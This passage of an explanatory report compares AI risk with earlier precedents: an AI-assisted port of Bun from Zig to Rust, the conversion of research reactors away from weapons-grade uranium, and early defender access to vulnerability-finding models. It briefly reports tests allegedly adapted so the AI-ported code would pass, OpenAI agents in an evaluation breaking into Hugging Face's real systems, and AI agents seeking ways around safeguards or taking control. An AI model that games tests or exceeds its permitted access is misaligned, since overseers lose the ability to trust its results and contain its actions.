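Those tests made the project possible. Bun has about 60,000 of them, which make more than a million separate checks. They are written in TypeScript, so they can test either version of Bun. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that the developers adapted some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner states that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out adapting them.

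At Anthropic's public prices, the port would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. At the same rate, porting a billion lines would cost about $310 million. Most old software would be harder to port, because few programs have such thorough tests or a creator available to supervise. The $165,000 also excludes Sumner's time and the team's later fixes.

### What happened after the merge

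Sumner merged the Rust code into Bun's main version on 14 May. Two days later, Hacker News users were discussing a report of a use-after-free error in it. Part of the program kept the address of some text without ensuring that the text stayed in memory. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* explains that ordinary code, not marked unsafe, could therefore trigger the error, which Rust is supposed to prevent. The proposed fix, according to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), was to mark the function involved as unsafe, which warns programmers to be careful but does not make the function safe.

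The report relied on Miri, a tool that checks Rust code for forbidden uses of memory while the code runs. Bun's developers now run Miri on a growing part of the code. Miri can reveal errors, but according to Rust's documentation it cannot prove there are none, because it checks only what happens in a particular run.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the instruction was left out too. But the Rust version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version. In one test, after 2,000 repetitions of the same task, the Zig version was using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the Rust version 0.6.

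Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, also put the Rust version into production. Its engineers had found that the Zig version's database connections could stop working after a pause, and told Sumner that the Rust version handled the same situation perfectly.

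The stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August after several missed dates. Two weeks later, the developers fixed another 202 issues. According to *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), at least ten were new faults in version 1.4, and one bug could corrupt memory on Windows. Version 1.4 also added many features, and the release notes do not separate faults in those features from faults in the port. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that the developers fixed a further 166 issues in October.

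Some programmers doubt that the port was worthwhile. Piirainen argues in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the number of unsafe blocks undermines the reason for switching, and that the same effort could have gone into writing more careful Zig. In July about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in unsafe blocks. That is close to Android's share, but Android's programmers wrote much of their Rust from scratch, while Bun's agents copied a design that relied on manual memory management. Bun also still depends on large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine.

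In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, attributes Bun's earlier troubles to Sumner rushing into problems he was not yet equipped to solve. Kelley has an interest in defending his language, just as Sumner, an Anthropic employee, has an interest in showing what the company's model can do. Sumner traces many of the bugs to Bun's unusual mixture of automatic and manual memory management rather than to Zig itself, and argues that a compiler enforces good habits more reliably than a style guide.

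To find out whether the port made Bun safer, researchers would have to search both versions equally hard for memory vulnerabilities and compare the counts. The raw counts are not comparable because the team has searched much harder since the merge. It has completed 11 rounds of AI security review, and automated tests feed random input to Bun's file-reading code around the clock.

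## How did research reactors give up weapons-grade fuel?

Dozens of research reactors gave up weapons-grade fuel after engineers developed denser low-enriched fuels that let them keep working almost as before. The United States, the main supplier outside the Soviet bloc, also began to deliver more weapons-grade fuel only if a reactor's operators promised to convert. The effort began in 1978 and is unfinished, because the reactors that use the most weapons-grade uranium have not converted.

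### Why research reactors used bomb material

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power stations. Uranium at 20 percent or more is highly enriched (HEU), and anything below that is low-enriched (LEU). Weapons-grade uranium is at least 90 percent uranium-235.

Research reactors produce neutrons for studying materials, testing nuclear fuel and making medical isotopes. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) packs a lot of uranium-235 into a small core, which gives an intense stream of neutrons. That concentration of uranium-235 also makes HEU useful in a bomb. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) explained that a bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium can sustain a chain reaction at about 50 kilograms.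 That is enough for the simplest kind of bomb, and more advanced designs need much less.

The United States first offered other countries reactor fuel enriched to 20 percent at a conference in Geneva in 1955. In 1958 it also began exporting highly enriched uranium (HEU), mainly because reactors performed better with it. The Soviet Union exported fuel enriched to as much as 80 percent. The later conversion program was partly an attempt to undo these decisions.

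In 2015 the world's civilian HEU stock was just over 60 tons, about a twentieth of military stocks. But many research reactors have less money for security than a military base, and a thief would need only tens of kilograms for a bomb. Fresh or lightly used fuel is the easiest to steal, because it gives off too little radiation to deter anyone from handling it. Some critical assemblies, which are test reactors that run at almost no power, store hundreds or thousands of kilograms of it.

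Lower enrichment is not always safer, because uranium-238, which makes up nearly all the rest of the uranium in the fuel, turns into plutonium inside a reactor. The National Academies compare two 40-megawatt reactors. One runs on natural uranium and makes about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for a bomb. The other makes less than 100 grams but needs about 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. Fuel enriched to just under 20 percent keeps both dangers fairly low.

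### Fitting more uranium into the same space

A reactor that switches from 93 percent fuel to 19.75 percent fuel needs much more uranium to get the same amount of uranium-235:

93 ÷ 19.75 ≈ 4.7

Replacing a kilogram of HEU therefore takes at least 4.7 kilograms of LEU. Reactors need more than that because LEU contains far more uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons. After allowing for this and other losses, the National Academies estimate the amount at 5.6 to 9.4 kilograms.

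All of the uranium has to fit into the old space, because a fuel assembly with a different shape could disrupt the cooling and the experiments around the core. In a typical fuel plate, particles of a uranium compound sit in a layer of aluminum. Manufacturers can fill only 50 to 55 percent of that layer with particles, so engineers looked for compounds that contain more uranium.

| Fuel | Most uranium per cubic centimeter | Use |
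|---|---|---|
| Aluminide, as used in 1978 | 1.7 g | HEU reactors |
| Improved aluminide | 2.3 g | Approved for LEU |
| Silicide | 4.8 g | Many converted medium-power reactors |
| Uranium-molybdenum particles | 8–8.5 g | Still in testing for high-performance reactors |
| Solid uranium-molybdenum foil | 15.9 g | Still in testing for high-performance reactors |

If the fuel layer stays the same thickness, LEU silicide can replace HEU fuel that contains at most about 0.85 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter (4.8 ÷ 5.6). That was enough for many medium-power reactors, including ones in France, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and Poland. High-performance reactors, which have small cores and very intense neutron beams, need LEU fuel with at least 6.5 grams per cubic centimeter.

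Uranium-molybdenum fuel looked promising in tests of small plates and of full-sized plates at low power. But in 2003, full-sized plates failed at higher power. The fuel particles had reacted with the aluminum around them and the plates had swelled, which could block the cooling water in a working reactor. Adding silicon to the aluminum or coating the particles reduced the reaction, but the plates still began to swell rapidly at about 70 percent of the fission density that Europe's high-performance reactors required.

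A solid foil avoids that problem because it contains no particles surrounded by aluminum. In December 2025 the Technical University of Munich reported in *Important fuel test for FRM II successful* that two foil plates had survived irradiation in a Belgian reactor. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US conversion program, reports in *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* that a similar American fuel is in its final tests before regulators consider it. Each round of testing takes two to four years and often depends on the results of the last, so one failure can delay a fuel by several years.

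Converted reactors are supposed to lose very little performance. An international study set that condition in 1980, and the US program has followed it ever since. At FRM II, the Technical University of Munich's reactor, the operators expect the neutron beams to weaken by at most 10 percent on average. The operators of two American reactors plan to make up their losses by running at higher power. The condition has slowed conversion, because engineers could have used existing fuels sooner if weaker beams had been acceptable. But without it, many operators would probably have refused to take part.

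### How the United States persuaded operators

The 1978 program began with reactors the United States had supplied to other countries, and expanded to American reactors in the 1980s. It paid for new fuels and helped operators work out whether their reactors could use them safely. Even when a suitable fuel is on sale, the studies, licensing and manufacturing can take almost nine years.

In 1992 Congress restricted HEU exports through the Schumer Amendment. A foreign reactor could receive American HEU only if no suitable LEU fuel existed and its operator promised to convert once there was one. In 1996, after a long gap, the United States resumed taking back used fuel it had supplied. This spared operators the cost of disposing of the fuel, and the United States expected them to cooperate with conversion.

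The Soviet Union started a similar program for the reactors it had supplied abroad, first lowering their fuel's enrichment to 36 percent and later aiming for less than 20 percent. By 2016 nearly all the reactors outside Russia that used Russian fuel had converted.

The US export law had much less effect when another country was willing to sell HEU. FRM II started up in 2004 with Russian HEU, a quarter of a century after the conversion program began. Its fuel is silicide, which the program had developed so that reactors could give up HEU, but FRM II's designers used it at 93 percent enrichment to get a very compact, powerful core. This is one of the few ways in which the program's research made HEU more useful.

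FRM II's license required it to reduce its fuel's enrichment to 50 percent or less by the end of 2010 if a suitable fuel was available. FRM II's *Facts on research and implication of the conversion* confirms that no fuel had yet been approved in 2026, although the university has applied for permission to convert. Opponents sued over the continued use of HEU, but Germany's highest administrative court ended the case in the reactor's favor, according to MLZ, the research center that operates the reactor's instruments.

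### How many reactors have converted?

By 2004, 39 of the 105 reactors on the US list had converted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. In December 2025 NNSA announced the 111th reactor "converted or verified as shut down" since 1978 (*111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan*). It is at Kyoto University, whose critical assembly has three cores. One now has silicide fuel and the other two have uranium-molybdenum.

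The total includes reactors that closed, and many of those were old enough that they might have closed anyway. According to FRM II, more than 70 reactors worldwide have actually converted. A reactor counts as converted as soon as it receives its first LEU fuel assembly, even if the rest of its core is still HEU. An earlier NNSA count of 109 included five medical isotope facilities, and the agency counted the Kyoto assembly twice, once for the first core and once for the other two.

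In 2016, the National Academies listed 74 civilian research reactors that used or planned to use highly enriched uranium (HEU), 32 of them in Russia. About ten have since converted or closed, including reactors in Ghana, Nigeria and Kazakhstan, so the total in 2026 is probably closer to 60.

The amount of HEU that reactors use each year has fallen much less than one would expect from the number of reactors. According to the 2016 report, seven reactors accounted for about 80 percent of annual use, or roughly 410 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms as enough to make a bomb possible, so those seven used about 16 times that amount a year. Six of them appear on FRM II's current list of reactors that run on fuel enriched to 93 percent. As of 2016, there were no plans to convert the seventh, MIR.M1 in Russia.

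Old fuel also has to be removed, because thieves could steal it even after a reactor shuts down. *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (Nuclear News, May 2026) reported that a team had taken the last 13.5 kilograms of uranium from a reactor that shut down in the early 1990s. By the early 2020s NNSA and its predecessors had removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,000 kilograms of HEU and plutonium worldwide, though not all of it came from research reactors.

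### Medical isotopes

Most diagnostic scans that use radioactive tracers rely on technetium-99m. Because its half-life is only six hours, hospitals obtain it from molybdenum-99, which has a half-life of 66 hours. Both decay too quickly to stockpile. Most producers make molybdenum-99 by placing small uranium targets in a research reactor, and for decades those targets were made of HEU. The reactor consumes only a few percent of the uranium-235 in an HEU target, so the waste is still highly enriched.

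LEU targets produce much less molybdenum from the same weight of uranium, so producers had to use denser targets or more of them, and deal with more waste. They also had to switch without interrupting supplies to hospitals. South Africa's main producer began large-scale production with LEU in 2010. In 2012 the US Congress passed a law to phase out HEU exports for isotope production and support American producers that didn't use HEU. A Dutch plant completed its switch in 2018, the US export ban took effect in January 2022, and a Belgian plant completed its switch in 2023. By then all the large producers outside Russia had stopped using HEU targets.

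### Delays and exceptions

The US program has repeatedly postponed its deadline. The table gives its plans as the National Academies collected them from budget documents.

| Year of plan | Reactors to convert or close | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 105 | 2014 |
| 2007 | 129 | 2018 |
| 2010 | 200 | 2020 |
| 2012 | 200 | 2025 |
| 2014 | 200 | 2035 |

Some of the early delay came from adding reactors to the conversion list. The list stopped growing after 2010, but the deadline slipped another 15 years because the new fuels were late and conversions in Russia had stalled.

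The National Academies proposed fuel enriched to 45 percent or less as an interim compromise. They estimated that every high-performance reactor in the United States and Europe except one could run on existing silicide fuel at that level without much harm to its work. None of the eight reactors on FRM II's 2026 list had switched to such fuel. The switch would have cost money and required its own safety reviews, but it could have kept weapons-grade uranium out of most of these reactors years before a permanent solution was ready.

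Russia could convert most of its remaining reactors with fuels that existed or were close to approval in 2016, but it has not made this a priority. The United States used to pay for such conversions, but the two governments ended this as relations worsened after 2014.

Naval reactors were never part of the program. American and British submarines use weapons-grade uranium so that one core can last as long as the vessel. French submarines run on LEU and need refueling, and Russia chose LEU for its newest icebreakers, so ships can run without HEU. The US Navy has shown little interest in switching. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) reports that NNSA is keeping enough enriched uranium for national security needs until the 2040s.

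The United States is also preparing a new civilian experiment with HEU, the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment in Idaho. It would need more than 600 kilograms of HEU, which is more than the world's civilian research reactors were using in a year. Its backers argue that an LEU version would have to be larger and would take longer to build. Critics reply that an exception like this makes it harder to ask other countries to give up HEU.

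### Is uranium just below 20 percent safe enough?

Uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), was once used mainly in research reactors. Now several companies want it for new power reactors, which would need it by the ton. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes the agency diluting surplus highly enriched uranium (HEU) to supply these companies.

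In 2024 Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Richard Garwin and two other specialists argued in the journal *Science* that the 20 percent limit is too high. They estimated that several hundred to about 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent could make a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, without further enrichment. They suggested a limit of 10 to 12 percent.

The IAEA, by contrast, classes all LEU as material that cannot be made into a nuclear explosive without further enriching or transmuting it. Supporters of the current limit add that a bomb made of LEU would be extremely heavy and hard to build. Uranium-238 also releases stray neutrons, which can set off the chain reaction too early in a simple design.

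These positions are easier to reconcile if we consider terrorists and governments separately. A terrorist group would struggle to steal half a ton of uranium and build an unusually difficult bomb with it, but a government might manage the bomb, or it could enrich the fuel further. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work of making it weapons-grade, so a country with enrichment machines could finish quickly.

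The quantity at each site matters too. HEU reactors on an earlier US list needed an average of 5 kilograms to operate. Such a reactor would need 28 to 47 kilograms of LEU, far too little for the bomb that Kemp and his colleagues describe, so conversion is clearly an improvement. The Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, however, uses about 120 kilograms of HEU a year and would need roughly 670 to 1,130 kilograms of LEU. At a reactor that large, or a power station that runs on HALEU, LEU fuel still needs serious protection.

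### Why substitution worked

The program had to deal with only about 200 reactors, whose owners and locations were mostly known. Inspectors can measure enrichment, so "below 20 percent" is an unusually clear target. There is no comparable number for how dangerous an AI model is. For a long time, most operators also depended on one of two governments for fuel, and both governments came to favor conversion.

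Operators gave up little, since the new fuel was supposed to do nearly the same job at nearly the same cost. Programmers who switch to Rust also give up little, but reactor operators had less to gain, because the main benefit of LEU, protection against the theft of weapons-grade fuel, goes to other people. Outside money and pressure were therefore essential. There was almost no commercial reason to develop silicide fuel for LEU reactors, so without the program it would probably have arrived much later, if at all.

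Cost could still delay the remaining conversions. The reactors that use uranium-molybdenum fuel will have to share the fixed cost of making it, and the price could become prohibitive if even one large customer stays with HEU. The American high-performance reactors will also be about 65 years old on average by 2030, so the National Academies suggested comparing the cost of converting them with the cost of building new reactors designed for LEU. The Academies knew of no planned research reactor that would use HEU, though two would use fuel containing plutonium, which can also be made into a bomb.

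## What happens when these methods are tried on AI?

The largest attempt to apply differential development to AI is in cybersecurity, where AI companies have given selected defenders early access to powerful models. The defenders have found flaws much faster than anyone has fixed them. In biology, there is little evidence yet of how much AI has helped defenders.

### Proposals for defensive acceleration

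The best-known proposal comes from Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for "d/acc", which can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration. Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin agreed that delaying technology is usually very harmful, but he thought AI was different enough to need special care. He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power in a government or company. Surveillance, which was on Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting, does not easily meet that condition.

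Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, also considered ways to slow AI down if defenses were not ready. The most drastic would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He would support this only if making companies liable for harm proved too weak.

In Britain, the idea led to a program for new companies. Entrepreneur First, an investment firm with offices in London and San Francisco, offered founders 12 weeks of living expenses in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their company, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

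Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a related proposal. Its section on societal readiness suggests using AI to strengthen society's defenses against AI misuse, for example by quickly patching flaws in critical infrastructure.

Moulange argues in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that most such plans stop too early. He divides the work into three steps: choosing an important area, developing technologies there that favor defenders, and making sure defenders benefit from them. He thinks people most often neglect the third. Researchers announce that a new AI tool will speed up vaccine development, but they may not have asked vaccine developers whether it is needed or checked that it is better than what those developers already use. Some tools have such poor instructions that a laboratory would need a month to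 get one working. The slow spread of far-UVC lamps and encrypted email supports his argument, because both technologies existed long before most people used them.

### Giving defenders access first

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations, but not the public, access to the model (Anthropic, 2026). They included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on billions of devices. Anthropic held the model back from the public because, it said, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

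In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need access to the best defensive tools.

On 6 October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security teams through a program with three levels of access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the least restricted level is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet that group's members. Each expansion helps more defenders but also makes it more likely that someone will misuse the access or let an attacker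 steal it.

OpenAI used a different version of this approach for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It released the model to customers but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic had withheld its model from everyone else, whereas OpenAI's version works only if ordinary users cannot get around its safeguards.

### Flaws found and flaws patched

Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to figures from Anthropic that CNA reported. The number comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large. Anthropic did not say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed. Mozilla reported fixing 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

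The data are better for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes a running count. The table compares the May count from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) with the count Anthropic (2026) published in November. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
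|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, or about 23 a week. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

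Some of the backlog doesn't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Even if half of those 3,225 were wrong, maintainers would have patched only about 18 percent of the real flaws.

Checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws by November, and in May some maintainers were so busy that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can move faster when they fix their own code. By Anthropic's own count, its customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

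The company VulnCheck is much more critical of the project. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes out of all 37,966 possible flaws, a success rate of 0.6 percent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 is the number for which maintainers have released a patch. The comparison with all possible flaws is unfair to Anthropic, because maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported. But the 12 percent figure may make the project look better than it is, since a released patch protects only the users who install it.

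VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest, but some of its criticisms are sound. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 reports in one set did not describe vulnerabilities. They rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic reports that outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the possible flaws they checked. That figure includes real flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and it excludes reports that were sent out unchecked.

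Maintainers may find reports easier to act on when the sender has checked them. KIberblick, a German technology site that runs a small AI-based search for flaws, says it checks every finding before sending it and that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 it has reported. That rate may also be high because maintainers find 120 reports easier to handle than thousands.

Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly listed flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be partly true, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the most dangerous flaws first. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed.

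Another approach is to reduce the amount of code that attackers can reach, which protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Like switching to a memory-safe language, this can deal with many flaws at once. Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessarily exposed code in 25 open-source projects. In response, the developers of OpenSSH, a common tool for remote access, put about 20 percent of its code out of reach of users who have not logged in (TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*).

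### How long does the head start last?

Early access helps only until attackers have a similar model. Many could get one by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can run privately. Its developer cannot take it back or watch how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed models, which only their developers can run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as a closed model from five months earlier.

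AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, a task it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that was not among the best of its time. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

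The head start can be compared with the time it takes to fix a flaw:

months of exposure = months until users install the fix − months of lag

The defenders' time to deliver a fix and the attackers' time to get a similar model are both counted from the day defenders get the new model. Suppose defenders take one month to find a flaw, two to check and report it, half a month to patch it and three to get the patch to users, for a total of 6.5 months. If attackers get a similar model after four months, they have 2.5 months to find and use the flaw. If they get one after seven months, the fix arrives in time. The table adds a flaw that takes three months to fix and one that takes 18, as might happen with hospital equipment. A result of zero means the fix arrives first.

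| Time until users install the fix | Exposure with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag | With a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.5 months | 2.5 months | 0 | 0 |
| 18 months | 14 months | 11 months | 6 months |

These fixing times are invented, except for the half month for the patch itself, which is based on Anthropic's report in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average is probably too low, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and nobody yet knew how long the rest would take.

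AISI warned against applying its estimated range to Mythos Preview, because the model was one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. If the range had applied, attackers would have had an open-weight model of similar ability between August and November 2026. A later test by AISI and its US counterpart suggests that the lag behind models like Mythos Preview may be longer. The Decoder reports that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

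The lag is also an average over many tasks, so the head start on an individual flaw may be much shorter. Publicly available models can already find many of the simpler flaws. A cheaper model also lets an attacker make more attempts. AISI estimates that one full run of the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious software flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company has concluded that flaws no longer stay secret for long, since different models increasingly find the same ones, and says that AI can help write fixes. It can agree to a longer deadline where a fix is especially hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure. Some serious flaws it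 reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished, and the maintainers of the affected software will get 30 more days.

Whether the shorter deadline helps depends on how often attackers find the same flaw. If they have a 5 percent chance of finding a given flaw each month, they will have found about 14 percent of unpatched flaws after three months (1 − 0.95³). At 30 percent a month, they will have found about 66 percent. Publishing after one month reveals every flaw that is still unpatched, so it does more harm than good unless the deadline makes maintainers work faster or users can protect themselves before a patch is available.

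Anthropic's ledger contains more than 1,600 duplicates, which *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines as flaws that Anthropic had listed twice. VulnCheck interprets them as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic's own repeat entries can't be used to measure how often outsiders find them.

### Defensive uses in biology

Moulange thinks a head start matters even more in biology, because attackers have several advantages there. Drawing on work by RAND, a US research institute, he points out that a pathogen copies itself, while someone has to manufacture every dose of vaccine. Attackers can choose among more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people and can try again if they fail. Defenders' main advantage is that they have more money and can work openly.

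Moulange concludes that AI tools that help both sides equally are not good enough. Software that designs proteins, for example, could help make either a vaccine or a more harmful pathogen. Bostrom regarded such advances as neutral, and the ratio of the two sides' costs would stay the same, but more people can afford an attack that costs $500,000 than one that costs $1 million. Moulange would give priority to tools that detect engineered DNA and trace it to the laboratory that made it. He says these offer attackers no advantage, which goes a little too far, since an attacker with a copy could check whether a design would escape detection.

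Surveillance has one measured benefit, the 80 percent cut in the work of SecureBio's reviewers. The figure comes from SecureBio itself, and it measures saved labor, not whether outbreaks were detected earlier.

The benefit of AI for vaccines depends on which step it speeds up. Design was already the quickest step for COVID-19. AI might save much more design time for an unfamiliar virus that lacks earlier research like the work on the MERS spike protein, but the vaccine would still have to go through trials.

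Access has also been a problem. Moulange praises Google DeepMind for giving trusted academic researchers early use of its biological models. But when he wrote, many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company. He also wants governments to change their rules, because slow computer systems and procurement can keep the newest models away from scientists working on national defense.

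Researchers have put more effort into measuring whether AI helps potential attackers. A randomized trial of 153 novices, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, tested whether AI models helped with laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those who could use the models, 5.2 percent completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

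The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. Only about nine people succeeded, so the trial cannot rule out that the models doubled a novice's chance of success. It also gives little evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist.

Moulange suggests running similar trials with defenders. Researchers could, for example, give a group of vaccine laboratories the genome of an unfamiliar virus, give half of them the latest AI models, and measure how long each laboratory takes to produce a candidate vaccine that protects animals.

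## Where do the precedents fail to fit AI?

The precedents fit AI worst when the danger comes from the AI system itself rather than from a person misusing it. An AI agent can look for a way around a safeguard, which a virus or a reactor core cannot do. AI is also changing faster than the earlier technologies did, customers often want its most dangerous abilities, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe.

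### One model for attack and defense

A far-UVC lamp does one job, which is of no use to an attacker, but a general AI model that can find flaws in software helps anyone who wants to find them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a system to reveal its weaknesses. The owner can use the results to repair the system, and an intruder can use them to break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defense may therefore also speed up offense.

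A developer can still give people different access to the same model, as Anthropic did when it gave defenders Mythos Preview first. The closest precedent is the screening of DNA orders. An AI company can make similar checks while it runs a model on its own computers, but not once it has released the model for anyone to download.

Even equal access may not favor attackers, because a software maker can search its code for flaws before releasing it. In 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents, described in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the defenders patched 54.3 percent of the flaws, while the attackers gained entry in 28.3 percent of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep the system running and prevent every intrusion. The paper promotes the kind of agent it tests, so this result needs independent confirmation. Every contest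 also had an active defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that optimism about defense assumes organizations will invest in it, and many may not.

### Decades against months

Reactor conversion has taken 48 years so far. HTTPS took about 25 years to spread from Netscape's browser to nearly all web browsing, although most of the growth came in the last five of those years.

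AI abilities have grown much faster. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AISI, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure.

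If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months for five years, it would grow about 33,000-fold, from one hour to 16 working years of a person's time. With a doubling time of seven months, the figure usually quoted in 2025, it would grow from one hour to about ten working weeks. Nobody knows whether either trend could last that long, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

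*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that if AI speeds up AI research, offensive abilities may arrive before the defenses against them, and that institutions may not speed up along with the technology.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, replies that AI would speed up defenders too. He is criticizing a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

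His argument is strongest for work that AI can do itself. But faster design would have saved little time on Moderna's vaccine. Far-UVC lamps need someone to pay for them, and the Bundibugyo trial needed approvals and safe access to patients. Some defenses can still spread quickly, as quantum-safe encryption did when a few companies updated their own software.

### When the system is the hazard

Vaccines and lamps protect people without changing the pathogen. A similar barrier around an AI system may fail because the system can search for gaps in it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's investigation.

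*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes three ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and armies could come to depend on it so heavily that they cannot switch it off. Someone could deliberately release a dangerous AI agent. Or AI systems that do AI research could advance faster than their safeguards.

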